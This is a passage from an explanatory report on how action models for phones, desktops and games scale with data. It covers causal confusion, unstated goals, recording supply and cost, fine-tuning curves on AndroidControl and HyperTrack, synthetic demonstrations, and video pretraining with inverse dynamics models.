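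They then investigated whether scale itself reduces copying, starting with a toy problem. A car should brake whenever there is an obstacle. The network has five inputs: whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake light is on (which means the car braked in the previous step), and three inputs of random noise. Since obstacles last for several steps, the light and the braking usually go together. The training data contains only correct driving. The measure of success is

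c = log p(brake | obstacle, light off) − log p(brake | no obstacle, light on)

The value of c is negative for a network that relies on the light and positive, with no upper limit, for one that relies on the obstacle. Every non-linear network that Yue and colleagues trained came to rely on the obstacle, and the deeper ones did so sooner. A linear network made no progress, even though a simple linear rule solves the problem perfectly.

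The full-sized Pixels2Play models were tested on recordings in which some frames had been replaced with frames from other scenes in the same game, while the record of past actions was left unchanged. A model that merely copies past actions would make almost the same predictions as before. The causality score measures how much the predictions change. It rose with model size and with the amount of data, except when the models were trained on only 30 million frames.

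The toy result may not carry over to recordings of people using software. In the toy problem, the real reason for braking is always visible and always predicts it correctly, so relying on it also gives the lowest loss. But a person's reason for clicking may not appear on the screen. The previous actions may then be the best evidence available, and training to reduce the loss will favour using them.

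The causality score measures how much a model relies on the images, not whether it draws the right conclusions from them. It kept rising even while models were overfitting. At some points in training, a 600-million-parameter model trained on 30 million frames scored higher than one of the same size trained on 500 million. Larger models might also score higher because they make more confident predictions, which have more room to change. Yue and colleagues suggest that scaling up models and data may be a practical solution to causal confusion. Their results make that plausible for games, but they did not test whether models with higher scores play better.

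When a model learns to copy the previous action, its loss can still follow the same form of scaling law. But copying lowers the loss without adding skill, so the loss becomes a poorer guide to how many tasks the model can complete, especially when data is scarce. A loss averaged only over the frames where the action changes would be more informative. Full-speed screen video has this problem, but recordings with one screenshot per action largely avoid it because the next tap is rarely the same as the last one.

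### Goals that nobody wrote down

Li and colleagues collected phone recordings that each begin with an instruction, which recordings of ordinary computer use generally lack. Suppose someone opens an email and is equally likely to reply, forward it, archive it or delete it. Even a perfect predictor can give the right button only a one in four probability, for a loss of 1.39 nats. With the instruction "archive this email", the loss falls to zero.

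Information theory gives the general rule:

H(action | screen) = H(action | screen, goal) + I(action; goal | screen)

H is the lowest average penalty that any predictor could achieve with the information after the bar. I is the extra information that the goal provides about the action. Leaving out the goal raises the irreducible loss E by exactly this amount. Because E is a constant, more compute cannot remove this increase. A longer history can, because someone who has opened the clock app and tapped the button for a new alarm has largely revealed the goal. This is probably one reason action models benefit from long memories.

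*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* gives an idea of how unpredictable people's behaviour is. The researchers recorded 20 people's phone use for a month without setting them any tasks, collecting 1,800 hours of screen time and 360,000 actions. They trained a model to describe what the user would do next, and let it search its notes on that user's earlier behaviour. Another model then rated each predicted action sequence from 0 to 1 by how similar it was to what the person did. Only 17.1% of the predictions scored at least 0.5, rising to 26% for those the model was most confident in. Predicting a sequence is harder than predicting one click, so these figures can't be converted into a value for E, but they suggest that it could be large.

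Developers can add goals to their data. Nayak and colleagues had experts devise realistic tasks and then carry them out. Yue and colleagues added goals afterwards by showing gameplay videos to a commercial vision-language model and prompting it for instructions the player might have been following, such as "move toward the skull gate". These models usually process only about one frame a second, so the researchers requested goals that take a while to achieve rather than momentary commands like "turn left".

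Models can also learn partly from recordings that have no goal. Of the roughly 19,000 episodes that Liu and colleagues collected, about 15,000 have no clear overall aim. Many came from a program that explored apps by choosing actions at random. The researchers still found these episodes useful for training, presumably because they show what happens after each click.

An experiment in the game Quake illustrates how a missing goal affects an agent. Yue and colleagues tested their models in a maze where a door opens only after the player presses three red buttons. Without an instruction, the models consistently failed to press all three. With the instruction "press the red button", they succeeded much more often, although there were only five attempts per condition. The researchers reason that walking past a button looks almost the same as stopping to press it, so the mistake barely affects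 the loss. A scaling law fitted to recordings without goals can therefore be accurate about how well a model predicts people's actions but give little indication of how well it follows instructions.

### Supply, cost and ageing

Developers of language models could collect trillions of tokens from the internet because people publish text, but hardly anyone publishes a log of their clicks. Liu and colleagues describe such recordings as costly to collect and "not naturally archived online". Related data that software can generate is much easier to get. Their collection has 17.1 million examples of where things are on a screen, about 900 times its number of recorded episodes.

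Open collections of desktop work are small. Nayak and colleagues call theirs, which covers 87 applications, the largest open set of expert videos for desktop use. *Cursor Streams*, which covers 105 applications, has nearly three times as many hours. *AGI-CAST*, for which researchers at the AI group p(doom) recorded their own screens at work, has over ten times as many. Game collections are larger, though the recordings for *D2E* (2025) are still modest; 14 annotators made them in 31 games. Video without a log of actions is the most plentiful. For *VideoAgentTrek* (2025), researchers downloaded 55,603 screen recordings, mostly tutorials, from just over 50 channels.

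| Collection | Contents | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Nayak and colleagues | Desktop software, with actions | 55 |
| *Cursor Streams* | Desktop software, with mouse events | 156 |
| *D2E* | Games, with actions | 335 |
| p(doom) | Researchers' screens at work | Over 600 |
| Yue and colleagues | Games, with actions | Over 8,300 |
| *VideoAgentTrek* | Tutorials and other screen video, without actions | About 10,000 |
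| Standard Intelligence | Screen recordings with contractors' labels | 40,000 |
| Pearce and colleagues | One game, with actions | About 75,000 |
| Standard Intelligence | Screen video, without actions | 11 million |

Standard Intelligence's figures are self-reported. Larger open datasets may also exist. gu-log's *DevvMandal Claims to Release the World's Largest Open-Source Computer-Use Recording Dataset* (2026) reports a release of 10,000 hours of recordings, but that claim is unverified.

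An hour of recording also contains few actions. *Cursor Streams* has 61,804 mouse events, or about 400 an hour. Kaplan and colleagues' smallest training set for their language-model scaling laws had 22 million tokens. Recording that many mouse events at this rate would take about 55,000 hours. Events and tokens aren't equivalent, and keystrokes would add to the count, but the open desktop recordings are still too small for the kind of experiment that established the laws for text. This shortage limits the range of dataset sizes over which a scaling law can be measured, but it doesn't change the law's exponent.

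Video can make up for part of the shortage if another model infers the actions from it, but some information is lost. In the test with the three ten-minute recordings, two of the researchers compared descriptions of the user's actions in pairs. Descriptions based on the compressed video alone won about 50% of their comparisons, while those that also drew on the log of keys and mouse movements won 86%. The video often didn't capture quick keyboard work, such as a single terminal command. Copyright can also be an obstacle. Yue and colleagues released their own recordings but not the gameplay videos they had taken from public sources.

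Storing video is cheap. The company Standard Intelligence built a 30-petabyte storage cluster for less than $500,000, according to *Standard Intelligence*, an account by its investor Sequoia Capital. If the cluster holds all 11 million hours, storage costs less than five cents an hour. People's time is the expensive part, but developers rarely publish what they pay for it. The best-known spending figure is for reinforcement-learning environments, in which models practise tasks, rather than for recordings. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on these environments in a year. That shows how much a developer may be willing to pay for training material.

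An employer can also record its own staff. p(doom) writes that office workers produce "billions of hours of uncaptured screencasts". In April 2026, Meta announced a program that logs employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and takes occasional screenshots. Meta said its models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers, according to Fox News' *Meta tracks workers to train AI agents*.

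The amount of computer work people do is a poor guide to how much of it developers will be able to use, because employee objections, security concerns and privacy law can all limit recording. After a petition against Meta's recording of employees' clicks and keystrokes drew more than 1,500 signatures, the company let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes or request an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Later in June, Meta decided to pause the program while it looked into security concerns (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees*). In Europe, such recording would probably violate privacy law, according to a legal expert cited in The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents*.

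Existing recordings may also become obsolete as websites, applications and operating systems change, as Liu and colleagues warn. Song, Song and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint in *Watch and Learn* about datasets that stay the same while software evolves. When a developer moves a menu, every recorded click on it is wrong for the new version. Text also goes out of date, but a model can still learn grammar from old text.

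If developers record h hours a year and a fraction δ of their useful recordings becomes outdated each year, the useful stock levels off at h/δ. For example, at a hypothetical 100,000 hours a year and a loss of 20%, it would never exceed 500,000 hours. The true rate of loss is unknown, but it is probably much lower for general habits, such as looking for a save button, than for the layout of a particular program. Where recordings become outdated quickly, a scaling curve plotted against total hours recorded will flatten early, even if the underlying law still holds for current recordings.

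## Fine-tuning on more, and more varied, software demonstrations

Most researchers who build action models for phones and desktops cannot get enough recordings to train one from scratch, so they fine-tune an existing model on recorded episodes. Their scaling experiments vary the number of episodes and measure step accuracy or task success instead of loss. The curves help developers decide whether to record more episodes, but they are not directly equivalent to the scaling laws for text models.

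### Phone tasks, from 5 to 13,604 episodes

Li and colleagues released their 15,283 phone episodes, which cover 833 apps, as AndroidControl. The training set contains 13,604 episodes from 769 apps. The researchers fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2S on random samples of 5, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 episodes and on the full training set. The model reads each screen as a text list of buttons and fields, without the image.

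The tests used two kinds of instruction. With a high-level instruction, the model gets only the goal, such as the Saturday alarm, and has to work out every step. With a low-level instruction, it also gets the annotator's description of the next step, such as "set the hours to 6", so it mostly just has to find the right element and act on it.

The table gives step accuracy in per cent. The "unseen" columns are averages over the three out-of-domain test sets (new apps, new tasks and new categories of app), which share some episodes.

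| Training episodes | High-level, in-domain | High-level, unseen | Low-level, in-domain | Low-level, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.9 | 25.7 | 55.7 | 56.6 |
| 10 | 30.6 | 30.4 | 56.4 | 58.2 |
| 100 | 43.3 | 42.3 | 58.6 | 62.1 |
| 1,000 | 57.6 | 51.0 | 72.3 | 70.5 |
| 10,000 | 69.6 | 57.8 | 81.9 | 75.8 |
| 13,604 | 70.8 | 58.5 | 83.2 | 77.5 |

Accuracy rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of episodes. For high-level instructions, a straight-line fit has an R² of 0.999 in-domain and 0.986 on unseen material, where 1 is a perfect fit. For low-level instructions, the values are 0.951 and 0.987. Refitting the high-level lines to the numbers in the table gives a gain of about 12.9 points in-domain and 9.4 points on unseen material for each tenfold increase in episodes.

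On high-level instructions, the gap between familiar and unseen material grew from about 1 point with 5 episodes to 12.3 points with the full set. In Kaplan and colleagues' text models, the gap stayed roughly constant.

Part of that growth comes from how the test works. A sample of 100 episodes can cover at most 100 apps, but the in-domain test episodes come from 296. With a small sample, many "in-domain" test episodes involve apps missing from the training sample. The in-domain test becomes a test of familiar apps only as the sample grows. The gap is therefore most meaningful at the largest sample sizes, where it is large. A model fine-tuned on all 13,604 episodes is about as accurate on unseen apps as one fine-tuned on 1,000 episodes is on familiar apps.

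The gap is smaller for low-level instructions, at 5.7 points. Tapping a button that someone has described is much the same in every app, but knowing which menu leads to it depends on the app.

Fine-tuning still improved accuracy where a longer prompt did not. Li and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro without fine-tuning, and on high-level instructions it got 41.8% of in-domain steps right with 5 examples in its prompt and 39.5% with 100. PaLM 2S outperformed every untuned model on these instructions once it was fine-tuned on 1,000 episodes.

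### How far the lines can be extended

Li and colleagues extended their fitted lines to estimate how many episodes a useful agent would need.

| Target | In-domain | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of low-level steps correct | 500,000 | 10 million |
| 95% of high-level steps correct | 1 million | 60 million |
| 95% of five-step tasks completed | 2 million | 150 million |

The task-completion estimates assume independent steps and no recovery from mistakes, so they require about 99% step accuracy. For in-domain low-level steps, the paper gives 500,000 episodes in its analysis but 1 million in its conclusion. Refitting the published accuracies gives about 470,000, so the lower figure is probably intended.

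One million episodes is 74 times the training set, and 60 million is about 4,400 times. Twenty annotators took a year to record AndroidControl. At that pace, they would need 65 years to record one million episodes and nearly 4,000 to record 60 million. A company with a thousand such teams could record 60 million in about four years, which would be expensive but not absurd. It therefore matters whether 60 million is the right number, but there isn't enough data to determine that.

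One problem is that Li and colleagues changed the training method partway along the curve. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, whose rank sets its size. They used rank 4 for the plotted results up to 100 episodes and rank 64, which makes the adapter 16 times larger, from 1,000 episodes upward. Some of the rise between 100 and 1,000 episodes therefore comes from the larger adapter rather than the additional data.

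The paper also includes results for rank 4 at the larger sizes, which show how much the choice of rank matters. The figures below are the number of episodes needed for 95% step accuracy on high-level instructions. Except for the published fit, they are calculated from the paper's accuracies and do not appear in it.

| Results used for the line | In-domain | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Published fit, rank 4 then rank 64 | 1 million | 60 million |
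| Rank 4 at all six sizes | About 6 million | About 180 million |
| Rank 64 only, from 1,000 to 13,604 episodes | About 1.6 million | About 4.5 billion |

The last estimate extrapolates from the rise in unseen accuracy from 51.0% at 1,000 episodes to 58.5% at 13,604. That is 7.5 points over 1.13 tenfold increases in episodes, or about 6.6 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, the remaining 36.5 points to 95% would take about 5.5 more tenfold increases, for a total of about 4.5 billion episodes.

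That number is no more trustworthy as a forecast than 60 million. The sampling error on each unseen test set is a little under one point, and if the model had scored 59.5% with the full set instead of 58.5%, the same calculation would give about 740 million. Estimates for unseen apps from the same experiment range over nearly two orders of magnitude, depending on which results one fits the line to. The in-domain estimates vary less, from 1 to 6 million.

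The straight line also cannot continue indefinitely. For high-level instructions in-domain, it would reach 100% step accuracy at about 2.2 million episodes, barely beyond the 2 million at which it predicts 99%. It has to bend before that, and nobody knows where. Another possibility is that the share of wrong steps falls by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in episodes. Between 1,000 and 13,604 episodes, the in-domain error rate fell from 42.4% to 29.2%, or about 28% per tenfold increase. At that rate, the model would need about 3 billion episodes to reach 95%, rather than the 1 million predicted by the straight line. The straight line fits the whole range better, but the two are hard to tell apart over the three largest dataset sizes, and their estimates differ by a factor of 3,000.

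Scores will probably also level off below 100%. Li and colleagues note that tests on recordings give no credit for valid routes that differ from the recorded one. If the annotator set the hour before choosing Saturday, a model that chooses Saturday first is marked wrong on two steps, although the alarm would be correct. More recordings would not remove this kind of error, because people differ in the order they choose.

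The model's input may also lack necessary information. With the full training set, the model got 82.5% of high-level steps right in Google's apps and 58.7% in other companies' apps. Popular apps tend to have better button labels, according to Li and colleagues, and a model that reads only a text list depends on those labels. With low-level instructions, the figures were almost equal (86.8% and 85.0%). Missing labels therefore seem to matter most when the model has to plan, though Google's apps may also be easier or more common in the training data.

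The fully trained model got every step right in 21.3% of the five-step test episodes and 7.6% of the six-step ones, with step accuracy of 64% to 71% at both lengths. If steps were independent, that accuracy would predict 11% to 18% for five-step episodes and 7% to 13% for six-step ones. The compounding formula is therefore about right for these short recorded episodes, where the model always continues from the annotator's screen and its mistakes don't affect later steps.

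### The same trend in Chinese apps

Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, ran a similar experiment on HyperTrack, their collection of 16,080 episodes in 674 Chinese Android apps. They fine-tuned UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model that works from screenshots and had already learned to operate software, on subsets that doubled in size from 16 to 8,192 episodes, and on the full training set of 13,555. Without this extra training, the model got 75.0% of HyperTrack steps exactly right in the paper's separate benchmark of existing models, excluding steps that open an app.

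Accuracy again rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of episodes. This agrees with the AndroidControl result, even though the language, the apps, the starting model and the form of the input all differ. Qu and colleagues found the same overall trend when they repeated the experiment with a second model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. A log-linear trend thus seems to be a fairly general result of fine-tuning on phone recordings, at least over the three orders of magnitude that these experiments cover.

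They also compared supervised fine-tuning, which is behaviour cloning, with a reinforcement-based method on the same recordings. In the second method, the model produces 16 answers for each recorded step, and a simple rule gives each answer one point for the right type of action and a second point for the right details. A click has the right details if it lands anywhere inside the box around the correct element.

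The method then compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose all 16 answers are clicks, but only 4 land in the box. Those 4 get a reward of 2 and the other 12 get 1, so the mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The advantage is +1.73 for each hit and −0.58 for each miss. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. When all 16 answers earn the same reward, they give no signal, so the method replaces that example with another.

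Reinforcement-based training gave higher accuracy than supervised fine-tuning at every amount of data, by a modest margin in-domain and a much larger one on unseen apps. Qu and colleagues did not isolate the cause. One plausible explanation is that supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the annotator's exact coordinates and wording, while in reinforcement-based training the reward is the same for any click on the right button. Reinforcement-based training also adjusts answers the model already produces, which may disturb less of what it had already learned.

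In the experiments with the second model, Qu and colleagues tried a reward that gave partial credit for clicks near the target, and the results were comparable to those from the all-or-nothing reward. Clicks make up 69.3% of the actions in the training set, so a real advantage should have been visible.

This result suggests that the shallow slope on unseen apps in AndroidControl need not be a fixed property of phone recordings, since a model can learn more about unfamiliar apps from the same recordings when the training method changes. However, the comparison holds the number of episodes equal but not the compute, and producing 16 answers for each step takes a lot of compute. Both methods also show the same log-linear trend.

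### Synthetic demonstrations and where they level off

If people are too slow, a program can make the demonstrations. The obvious method is to have a strong model invent tasks, attempt them and keep the results. *OS-Genesis* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reverses the order with a four-stage method in which the actions come before the tasks.

1. A program works through phone apps and websites, clicking on whatever it can, and saves the screen before and after every action.
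2. GPT-4o describes each change as a small instruction, such as opening a particular drop-down menu, and then invents a larger goal that this step could serve.
3. GPT-4o attempts the larger goal in the live software, which produces a full episode.
4. A scoring model, also built on GPT-4o, rates the episode from 1 to 5 for completeness and coherence. An episode rated 5 comes up in training five times as often as one rated 1.

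The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on 1,000 of these episodes and tested it in AndroidWorld, a set of tasks on a simulated phone. It completed 17.4% of them, against 0.9% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuned instead on 1,000 episodes from tasks that GPT-4o had invented in advance, it completed 6.3%, and on 1,500 from an extended version of that method, 9.8%. The model therefore did better with fewer, higher-quality episodes, an effect that a curve plotted only against the number of episodes cannot show.

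Sun and colleagues took the apps for exploration from the test environments, so AndroidWorld here measures skill in familiar apps. AndroidControl is the harder test, because their data covered only 20 of its 833 apps. On AndroidControl's high-level instructions, the same model's success rate rose from 28.9% to 44.5%. Some of what the model learned in a few apps evidently carried over to many others.

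Sun and colleagues found that performance in AndroidWorld rose with the number of synthetic episodes, then levelled off. They suggest two causes: the limited capacity of the models they trained, and the limits of what GPT-4o could find and complete in the available apps. The second seems likely to matter a great deal. A GPT-4o agent completed only 23.7% of the AndroidWorld tasks, so the episodes it generated contain few good examples of the harder ones. Generating more episodes from the same source adds more examples of what the trained model can already do. A better teacher model or a wider set of apps could raise the plateau.

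Agents trained on 1,000 synthetic episodes reached a little over 80% of the average success rate of agents trained on 1,000 human episodes from AndroidControl. But when GPT-4o carried out 500 tasks that people had written, the resulting episodes trained worse agents than episodes from the reversed method. Sun and colleagues point out that a task written in advance may not fit the state of the software. For example, an agent can't delete a certain note if the phone has no such note.

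*Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025) combined human recordings with model-generated data. Two annotators recorded 312 tasks on Windows computers in a single day. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, then wrote plausible reasoning for each recorded action. For each recorded screen, the researchers also showed Claude the screen and the steps that had led to it, and collected nine alternative actions with reasoning. This produced about 27,000 training examples.

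They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-72B on different versions of the data and tested it on 141 tasks in live Windows software.

| Training data | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 14.9 |
| 312 human episodes | 17.2 |
| 3,120 episodes by Claude alone | 26.2 |
| 312 human episodes and 2,808 by Claude | 26.9 |
| 312 human episodes with nine added actions per step | 36.0 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet itself completed 32.6% of the tasks. With 141 tasks, the standard error on these scores is three to four percentage points. The gain from human episodes alone, about three tasks, could therefore be chance, as could the trained model's lead over Claude, but the gain from 17.2% to 36.0% is too large to be chance.

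This result does not show that human recordings are worth little, because the human-only version had about a tenth as many training examples as the full one. Nobody tested 3,120 human episodes, which the same two annotators could have recorded in about ten days. The result does suggest that human recordings contribute a series of correct screens, whereas Claude's own episodes can go wrong early and stay wrong. Claude contributes reasoning about what to do at each screen. When they examined 50 tasks that the model completed only after training, along with tasks it still failed, He and colleagues found that it had improved mainly in planning and in noticing and correcting mistakes. They saw no significant improvement in its knowledge of particular programs or in where it clicked.

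The benefit of more demonstrations also depended on the model. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL on the same 27,000 examples raised its score from 5.0% to 6.4%, a gain of about two tasks. The researchers attribute the small gain to the smaller model's weaknesses in knowledge and clicking, which the data did little to fix.

With so few recordings, the model also saw few examples of when to stop, and extra actions could not make up for this. More than 90% of the 312 episodes had at most 15 steps. When the researchers raised the limit on live tasks from 30 steps to 50, the trained model's score fell from 36.0% to 31.4%, largely because it didn't recognise that it had finished and went on to undo its own work. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in their phone model. At the end of episodes with a high-level instruction, it correctly declared the task over only 38.6%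 of the time, and often scrolled instead. Each episode contains many clicks but only one ending, so a collection of short tasks has few examples of stopping and hardly any of stopping after a long run.

Liu and colleagues report another apparent plateau. They trained on growing fractions of their ScaleCUA data and found that the gains followed a logarithmic trend, with most levelling off beyond 75% of the data. A logarithmic trend with no plateau would look roughly the same. Going from 75% to 100% of the data is only an eighth of a tenfold increase on a log scale, so a test score that rises 8 points per tenfold increase would rise by one point. On one set of web tasks, success kept rising nearly in proportion to the amount of data, which is faster than a logarithmic trend. The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of adding episodes, because the data consists mostly of examples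 of where things are on a screen.

### More episodes or more variety

A developer who can afford to record another 10,000 episodes has to choose between apps already in the dataset and new ones. The curves from AndroidControl and HyperTrack don't show which helps more, because the larger samples had both more apps and more episodes per app. In AndroidControl, five random episodes cover at most five apps, while the full training set covers 769, with an average of about 18 episodes each.

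The AndroidControl results hint that new apps are what teach a model to handle unfamiliar software. On unseen material, high-level accuracy rose by 11.9 points from 10 to 100 episodes, by 8.7 from 100 to 1,000, and by 6.8 from 1,000 to 10,000. The in-domain gains over the same intervals were 12.7, 14.3 and 12.0 points, with no such decline. Nearly every episode added to a very small sample can bring a new app, but most episodes added to a large sample come from apps it already includes. If the model learned to handle unfamiliar software from new apps, its gains on unseen apps would therefore shrink as they did here. Other explanations are possible, including the change of adapter, so the experiment is still needed.

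Tasks can vary independently of apps. *Android in the Wild*, an earlier collection, has about 505,000 episodes in Android apps, but Li and colleagues count only about 1,600 distinct instructions among them, an average of about 300 recordings each. AndroidControl has 14,548 distinct instructions in 15,283 episodes. Training the same model separately on equal numbers of episodes from each collection would begin to test whether variety in tasks matters, although the collections also differ in their apps and in how they describe the screen. Li and colleagues did not make that comparison.

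The best evidence on task variety comes from Sun and colleagues, whose methods can be compared at 1,000 episodes each. They converted each instruction into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured variety as the average distance between these lists. Their reversed method produced more varied instructions and actions than the other synthetic methods, and it trained better agents. But its tasks also fitted the software better, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of variety.

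The same measurements showed that people recording demonstrations wrote highly varied instructions but carried them out with a narrow range of actions. Sun and colleagues suggest that people fall back on familiar routines. This may help explain why the nine added actions per step were so useful in He and colleagues' experiment. The additions were other reasonable actions on screens that people had already reached, with no new apps, tasks or screens. The explanation is uncertain because the additions also included a stronger model's reasoning, and no version of the experiment added varied actions without it.

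Some skill carries over to a new operating system without any recordings from it. He et al. trained only on Windows and tested on OSWorld, a set of tasks on a Linux desktop. On the 339 tasks that can be completed, success rose from 4.4% to 10.9%. The gain on Windows was 21 points, so less than a third of it carried over in absolute terms, and some of that may come from programs such as Chrome that look much the same on both systems.

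The overall OSWorld score understates the transfer. It rose only from 11.1% to 14.9% because 30 of the benchmark's tasks are impossible, and an agent passes those by giving up. Before training, the model gave up often, so it passed 86.7% of the impossible tasks, compared with 63.3% after training.

Liu and colleagues' data covers six platforms, the most of any of these collections. Their largest model completed 47.4% of one set of web tasks but only 7.1% of tasks on macOS, and they attribute the low macOS scores to features specific to that system. They did not train one model on a single platform and another on all six with the same number of examples, so it is impossible to tell whether the variety of platforms or the amount of data helped.

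HyperTrack also tests models on a new type of device. All its training episodes come from phones, but some test episodes come from tablets, where the same app may arrange its buttons differently. This measures how well a model handles a new layout. Because the training set has no tablet episodes, it does not show how much recording on more devices would have helped.

Liu and colleagues did vary some other ingredients one at a time, using a model of 3 billion parameters.

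- Aimless exploration: adding the episodes from random exploration raised success on web tasks from 8.4% to 14.3%, but on OSWorld only from 7.9% to 8.5%, or about two tasks.
- Altered screenshots: cropping elements and joining screenshots together raised accuracy at finding small targets on professional software from 37.8% to 41.3%, without any new recordings.
- General images and text: as the share of material unrelated to software grew, performance on software tasks gradually declined, while performance on general tests improved up to a share of about 75%.

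The effect of variety thus depends on its kind. Varied layouts and routes through software seem to help, while unrelated material takes up capacity the model could use to learn from the software data. The effects also differ too much between tests for a single number to describe the value of diversity well.

There is hardly any evidence on how the number of people recorded affects a model. Twenty annotators recorded AndroidControl. For the last four months of recording, Li and colleagues asked them to play 20 invented people with different jobs, hobbies and weekend plans, which varied their goals but probably not how they used a phone. A study by He and colleagues had two annotators. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* used data from 20 people. If people differ mainly in their goals, a few annotators with a long list of tasks may be enough. If they differ in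 their habits, such as using shortcuts or menus, a model trained on a few people will be worse at predicting what others do, though it may complete tasks just as well.

A robotics study shows how to run a proper experiment. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) separately varied the numbers of environments, objects and demonstrations, then tested robots in new environments with new objects. Performance improved roughly as a power law in the number of environments and objects. Once each environment or object had enough demonstrations, adding more made little difference.

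No published study of software agents appears to match that design, although AndroidControl would probably allow a small version of it. A researcher could train one model on 1,000 episodes from 50 apps (20 per app) and another on 1,000 episodes from 500 apps (two per app), then test both on the same unseen apps. If the second model did much better, the extrapolation to 60 million episodes would be too pessimistic for a developer who records a few episodes in each of many apps. If the two did equally well, the number of episodes would be the constraint, and it would be much harder to improve the shallow slope on unseen apps by choosing recordings more carefully.

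## Pretraining on screen video

Recording demonstrations is slow, but screen video without a log of actions is plentiful. Several groups have used such video for behaviour cloning by training a second model to infer the actions from the video frames. If this works, researchers can study scaling over a much wider range of dataset sizes than AndroidControl's 13,604 training episodes allow.

### Inferring actions from video

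The method has four steps.

1. People use the software while a program records the screen and every key press, click and mouse movement.
2. Researchers train an inverse dynamics model on these recordings. It sees the screens before and after each moment and learns to infer what the person did.
3. They run the inverse dynamics model on a large collection of unlabelled video, which gives every stretch of video a set of inferred actions.
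4. They train the action model on the newly labelled video by behaviour cloning. It sees only the past, because an agent using live software can't see the future.

The method relies on it being much easier to infer a past action than to predict the next one. In the earlier example of the open email, a model that sees only the email can assign the right button a probability of at most one in four. If it also sees the next second of video, in which the email moves to the archive, it can assign that button a probability close to one. Inference is easier because the model only has to learn how software responds, and not also what people want.

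*D2E* measured how much the later screens help. It trained inverse dynamics models on six games and varied how much future video they received. Keyboard accuracy was 39% with no future video, 49% with 50 milliseconds and 73% with 100, then stayed between 73% and 77% with more. For horizontal mouse movement, the correlation between the inferred and true values rose from 0.11 to 0.80 with the first 50 milliseconds.

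Games respond to a key press within a few frames, but office software can take much longer to show what someone did. Standard Intelligence gives the example of copying text with a keyboard shortcut, an action a model can't label until the person pastes the text, possibly minutes later.

### Video PreTraining in Minecraft

Researchers at OpenAI were the first to use this method on a large scale, for an agent that plays Minecraft with a mouse and keyboard at 20 frames a second. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained an inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of play by contractors. On held-out recordings, it predicted 90.6% of key presses correctly and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movement. They found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video online and discarded segments with overlays such as the player's face, which left about 70,000 hours to label.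 They trained a 500-million-parameter action model on this data for 30 passes, which took nine days on 720 graphics processors.

This model made an average of 0.19 crafting tables, the workbenches that players need for most tools, per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. Fine-tuning on recordings of contractors building houses raised the model's crafting-table rate 213-fold. Baker and colleagues also fine-tuned a 248-million-parameter version on videos of the early game and continued with reinforcement learning. It made a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes proficient players more than 20 minutes, in 2.5% of ten-minute games. Reinforcement learning from a random starting point earned almost no reward. Thus, although the pretrained model played poorly at first, further training could build on it successfully.

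The researchers also trained action models on different amounts of data, from 1 hour to the full 70,000 hours. More data generally produced better players, but some skills appeared only with large amounts. Without fine-tuning, models trained on up to 1,000 hours built no crafting tables, and models began to build them only with more than 5,000 hours. A plot of the results up to 1,000 hours would therefore have shown no progress on this skill. After fine-tuning on house-building, only the model pretrained on all 70,000 hours made stone tools.

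These results don't amount to a scaling law, partly because the models differed in more than the amount of training data. Those trained on up to 1,000 hours used contractors' recordings with true labels, while those trained on 5,000 hours or more used web video with inferred labels. All had 71 million parameters except the one trained on the full set, which had 500 million, so its size may partly explain why it made stone tools.

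The labelling needed little data. Baker and colleagues trained inverse dynamics models on different amounts of contractor play, used each to label the same videos, and trained an action model on each set of labels. The action models crafted items only if the inverse dynamics model had trained on at least 10 hours of play, and they improved little when it had trained on more than 100. The researchers put the cost of the necessary contractor data at about $2,000, or $20 an hour if that covers 100 hours.

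Loss did not reliably predict how well the models played. Larger models had a lower loss on held-out web video, as in the text studies, but the 71-million-parameter model played better straight after pretraining than the models with 248 million and 500 million. Fine-tuning on house-building reversed the order, and the largest model then had both the lowest loss and the best play. Baker and colleagues suspect that the larger models had learned visual peculiarities of web video and that fine-tuning quickly corrected this. The comparison is imperfect because the largest model also went through the data twice as many times as the others.

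Researchers also have to choose which loss to plot. Loss on inferred labels measures how well the action model reproduces the output of the inverse dynamics model, including its mistakes. The main model's loss on web video kept falling during training, but its loss on the contractors' recordings began to rise after 7 of the 30 passes. Its play didn't get noticeably worse, and its performance after fine-tuning continued to improve. A smooth power law in either loss would have misled researchers about the model's usefulness.

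### From one game to many

An inverse dynamics model for Minecraft only has to handle one program, but ordinary screen video contains thousands. *D2E* trained a single inverse dynamics model on many games and tested it on two new ones. On six familiar games, its keyboard accuracy ranged from 61% to 86%. On the shooter Battlefield 6, which was new to it, its accuracy was 48%, compared with 62% for a model adapted to that game. On Ogu and the Secret Forest, a new two-dimensional adventure game, it got 28%, though the adapted model got only 12%. It also misjudged the scale of mouse movements in Battlefield 6 by a factor of more than three. Adding a short labelled sample from the game to the start of its input reduced this error to about 7%.

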